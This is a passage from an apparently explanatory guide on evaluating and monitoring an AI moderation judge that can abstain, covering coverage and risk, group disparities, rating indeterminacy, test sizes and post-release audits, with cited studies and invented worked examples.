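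In the matched test, any verdict on a context-dependent text shown without its context counts as an error, even if it matches what the author meant. A perfect judge could therefore rule on at most two-thirds of the versions without error. Judge A rules on 160 of the 300 versions and gets 20 wrong, which gives a coverage of 53 per cent and a risk of 12.5 per cent. Judge B rules on 246 and gets 50 wrong, which gives a coverage of 82 per cent and a risk of 20.3 per cent. To compare them fairly, the builder should raise Judge B's threshold until it also covers 53 per cent, then see which judge makes fewer errors.

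A curve drawn from ordinary labels has the same flaw as ordinary accuracy, because it improves when the judge confidently shares the annotators' guesses.

### When abstaining widens the gap between groups

Abstaining can lower a judge's overall error rate without lowering it for every group. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) plotted separate curves for different groups in five datasets. One dataset contained 448,000 online comments labelled for toxicity, grouped by their label and by whether they mentioned Christianity. The others contained photographs, chest X-rays and pairs of sentences.

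Average accuracy improved on all five datasets as the models abstained more, but the results were much less encouraging for the group on which each model had done worst. On the toxicity comments, that group's accuracy sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell. On the celebrity photographs it fell steadily, because the model was more likely to be wrong about that group when it was confident. Every group gained on the sentence pairs, but the worst group gained less than the next-worst. When the model answered half as many cases, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65 to 75 per cent and the next-worst group's from 77 to 95 per cent.

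The models had learned shortcuts, such as associating a word or a background with a label. A shortcut produces confident mistakes on the cases where it fails, and abstaining on low confidence leaves those mistakes in place. The same could happen with slurs, as in this invented example:

| | Other posts | Posts with reclaimed slurs | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of posts | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
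| Errors with no abstentions | 90 (10%) | 40 (40%) | 130 (13%) |
| Abstentions | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Errors among the remaining verdicts | 10 of 710 (1%) | 38 of 90 (42%) | 48 of 800 (6%) |

The overall error rate halves, but the error rate on posts by people who reclaim slurs rises slightly. The judge also abstains less often on these posts, giving a verdict on 90 per cent of them compared with 79 per cent of the others, even though its verdicts on them are wrong more often.

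Low coverage can be unfair too. If the judge abstained on every post with a slur, it would make no errors on these 100, but gay users' jokes would wait for review while everyone else's went through. The builder should report both coverage and selective risk for each group. The builder can group posts by slur, dialect or language, which avoids having to predict an author's identity.

Jones and colleagues reduced the problem with a training method that aims for similar accuracy across groups before any abstention. Abstaining then improved accuracy for every group. The method needs group labels during training, and the researchers tested it on models that are now old. Their mathematical analysis also shows that abstention tends to magnify any existing gap between groups, so a builder who finds that a judge gets 40 per cent of reclaimed slurs wrong should try to fix that before adjusting the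 abstention threshold.

### Texts with more than one defensible verdict

The gnome cartoon doesn't fit any row of the matched test, because people who have seen the drawing still disagree about it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies how such cases distort tests of AI judges. "Rating indeterminacy" means that a rater could reasonably give more than one rating.

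The usual method makes each person choose one answer, takes the majority's choice and measures how often the AI judge agrees with it. Suppose ten people all think the cartoon could reasonably count as either a violation or acceptable satire, but eight choose "acceptable" when forced to pick one. A judge that also rates both answers as reasonable but picks "violation" when forced would be marked wrong, even though its assessment of the cartoon matches theirs.

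Guerdan and colleagues propose asking human raters for a response set, which is every answer they consider reasonable. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, the judge chosen by the usual method performed up to 31 per cent worse than the judge chosen with response sets.

An earlier version of the paper shows how this can happen with toxicity. It used Civil Comments, a large public dataset whose published ratings don't separate "not toxic" from "hard to say". The researchers therefore had to assume how many of the people in that combined category would also have accepted "toxic" as a reasonable answer. They then measured how often each model agreed with people on whether to allow a comment.

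| Supposed share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

Sonnet scored better than the other model on the usual measure of agreement in every row. The dataset doesn't record which row is true, so nobody knows. Both models are old, but testing a newer one on the same ratings would leave the same uncertainty.

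One remedy in the earlier version is to add a "Maybe" option for raters who find both answers reasonable. In simulations, one rating per item with this option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it. For a judge of offensive speech, "Maybe" is too vague, because raters would choose it for both the cartoon and the sentence whose author nobody knows. A form that already offers "cannot tell" for missing facts therefore needs a separate "either verdict is defensible" option.

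The builder can then keep contested texts in a separate part of the test. There, the builder should count either defensible verdict as correct until the platform settles the point in its written rule, but should count abstaining for lack of context as an error.

People's abstentions are useful data. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recorded them in a small study, not about offensive speech, in which seven people compared pairs of chatbot responses. The raters gave a definite answer to 90.7 per cent of questions about which response was better overall, and to 96.9 per cent of questions about a single quality, such as which was more specific. When two raters both answered, they agreed 62 per cent of the time on the overall choice and 92 per cent on single qualities. The researchers picked most of the 23 cases because AI judges disagreed about them, so these rates don't apply to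 ordinary chatbot responses.

For moderation, this suggests asking reviewers narrower questions before the verdict, such as whether the author is quoting someone and whom the words are aimed at. Two reviewers who agree on those answers but not on the verdict probably disagree about the rule. If they can't answer the narrower questions, they are probably missing a fact.

Cao and colleagues also show that ignoring abstentions can reverse a result. Their 21 AI judges agreed more about single qualities than about overall choices when the researchers counted only comparisons on which both judges gave a clear answer and repeated it after the two responses swapped places. Counting the lack of a clear answer as a separate category reversed the result in the main group of 19 judges, where kappa was 0.43 for single qualities and 0.49 for overall choices. A builder who measures agreement between a judge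 and human reviewers should likewise keep "insufficient context" as one of the answers instead of dropping those posts.

### Checking the fact that the judge names

A judge may abstain on the right text for the wrong reason. If most of the test texts depend on the speaker, a judge that always answers "I need to know who is speaking" will usually be right, even if it can't tell which context is missing. The test should therefore contain similar numbers of texts for which the missing context is the speaker, the parent comment, the target or the picture.

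Comparing the named fact with the one that annotators named is a start. The builder can also supply the fact and see what happens.

| What the builder supplies | What the judge does | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The named fact, with opposite values | Gives opposite verdicts | The fact was the missing one |
| The named fact, with opposite values | Gives the same verdict both times | The fact doesn't matter, or the judge ignores it |
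| The named fact | Still abstains | Another fact is missing too, or the judge abstains on this kind of text by habit |
| An unrelated fact, such as the day of the week | Starts giving verdicts | The judge was reacting to the lack of any context |

For "You f-words are all the same", the builder might say only that the author is gay. A judge that still abstains could be right, since the author may be insulting strangers. The judge should then ask who the audience is, and the builder should add that information before marking the abstention as wrong.

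If Judge A named the right fact for only 60 of the 80 texts on which it correctly abstained, its useful recall would be 60 per cent. The other 20 abstentions would still prevent bad guesses, but they would send reviewers looking for the wrong fact.

### How many texts the test needs

A judge can get a perfect score on a short test by luck. If its true error rate were 5 per cent, its chance of getting 59 random texts all right would be 0.95 to the power of 59, or just under 5 per cent. A builder who sees no errors on 59 random texts can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is below 5 per cent. If the judge makes any errors, the builder needs a longer test to support the same claim.

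| Errors found | Texts needed to show an error rate below 5% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |

Showing that the error rate is below 1 per cent takes 299 texts without an error.

These numbers apply separately to each claim the builder wants to make. Checking each of three slurs for both wrongful removals and missed attacks takes six sets of 59 texts, or 354 in all. The three versions of a text aren't independent of each other, and neither are ten sentences written from one template, so they can't be counted as separate texts. The texts must also be a random sample of the kind of post the claim is about, because results on memorable examples are weak evidence of how the judge handles a platform's ordinary posts.

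With 100 texts, Judge A's recall of 80 per cent could reflect a true rate from about 71 to 87 per cent, and Judge B's 50 per cent a true rate from about 40 to 60 per cent. A sample of this size is enough to tell these two judges apart, but it would not be if they had scored 80 and 75 per cent. AgentAbstain has 30 to 39 pairs for each kind of problem, and even a perfect score on 30 pairs would only show that the true error rate is below about 10 per cent.

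### Monitoring after release

Once the judge is working on real posts, the builder no longer knows the right answers in advance. Appeals supply some of them, but only for posts whose authors appeal. Suppose the judge removes 10,000 posts in a month, 500 authors appeal and reviewers reverse 200 of the removals. Reversals are then 40 per cent of appeals and 2 per cent of removals, but neither figure is the rate of wrongful removal.

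An audit of decided cases can estimate how often the judge gets them wrong. If auditors look into 300 randomly chosen removals and find 24 wrong, the error rate for removals is probably between 5 and 12 per cent. The auditors need access to the thread, the picture and any explanation from the author. They should first record a verdict based only on what the judge saw, then another based on the full context. If the verdict changes, the judge should have abstained or looked for more context.

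Posts that the judge left up also need an audit. Violations are so rare among them that a small random sample may contain none. Auditors can improve their chance of finding attacks like "A brick is more effective" by taking extra posts from places where violations are more likely, such as threads with other removed comments. They can then weight the results by how common such posts are.

Rerunning the judge's known errors with more context also helps. *Watch Your Language* (2023) reports such a test on older language models that moderated individual Reddit communities. Of 8,859 errors, 4,131 were on comments that replied to another comment. Adding the parent comment corrected 35 per cent of those 4,131 errors. It corrected 40 per cent of the wrongful flags but only 6 per cent of the missed violations. The researchers reran only the errors, so their result doesn't show how many correct verdicts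 would have become wrong with the parent comment added. A builder should therefore rerun a sample of correct verdicts too.

When the judge abstains on a post, reviewers should record whether they found the missing fact, whether it was the one the judge had named, and whether their verdict differed from the judge's best guess. If reviewers nearly always confirm that guess, the judge is probably abstaining too often. If they rarely find the fact, the platform may be sending the cases to the wrong people. When a post's author adds context on appeal, the builder can track how often that context leads to the reversal of a removal, and add those posts to the next version of the test.

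A change in the abstention rate is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show the cause. The rate might fall because the platform has started sending more context, which is good, or because an update has made the judge more likely to guess. The builder can tell which happened by rerunning the matched test, with some new texts in case the old ones are now in the training data.

The builder should also run the test before replacing the underlying model. In AgentAbstain, newer Claude and Gemini models were better at abstaining than earlier ones, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively. Newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at completing tasks but worse at abstaining.
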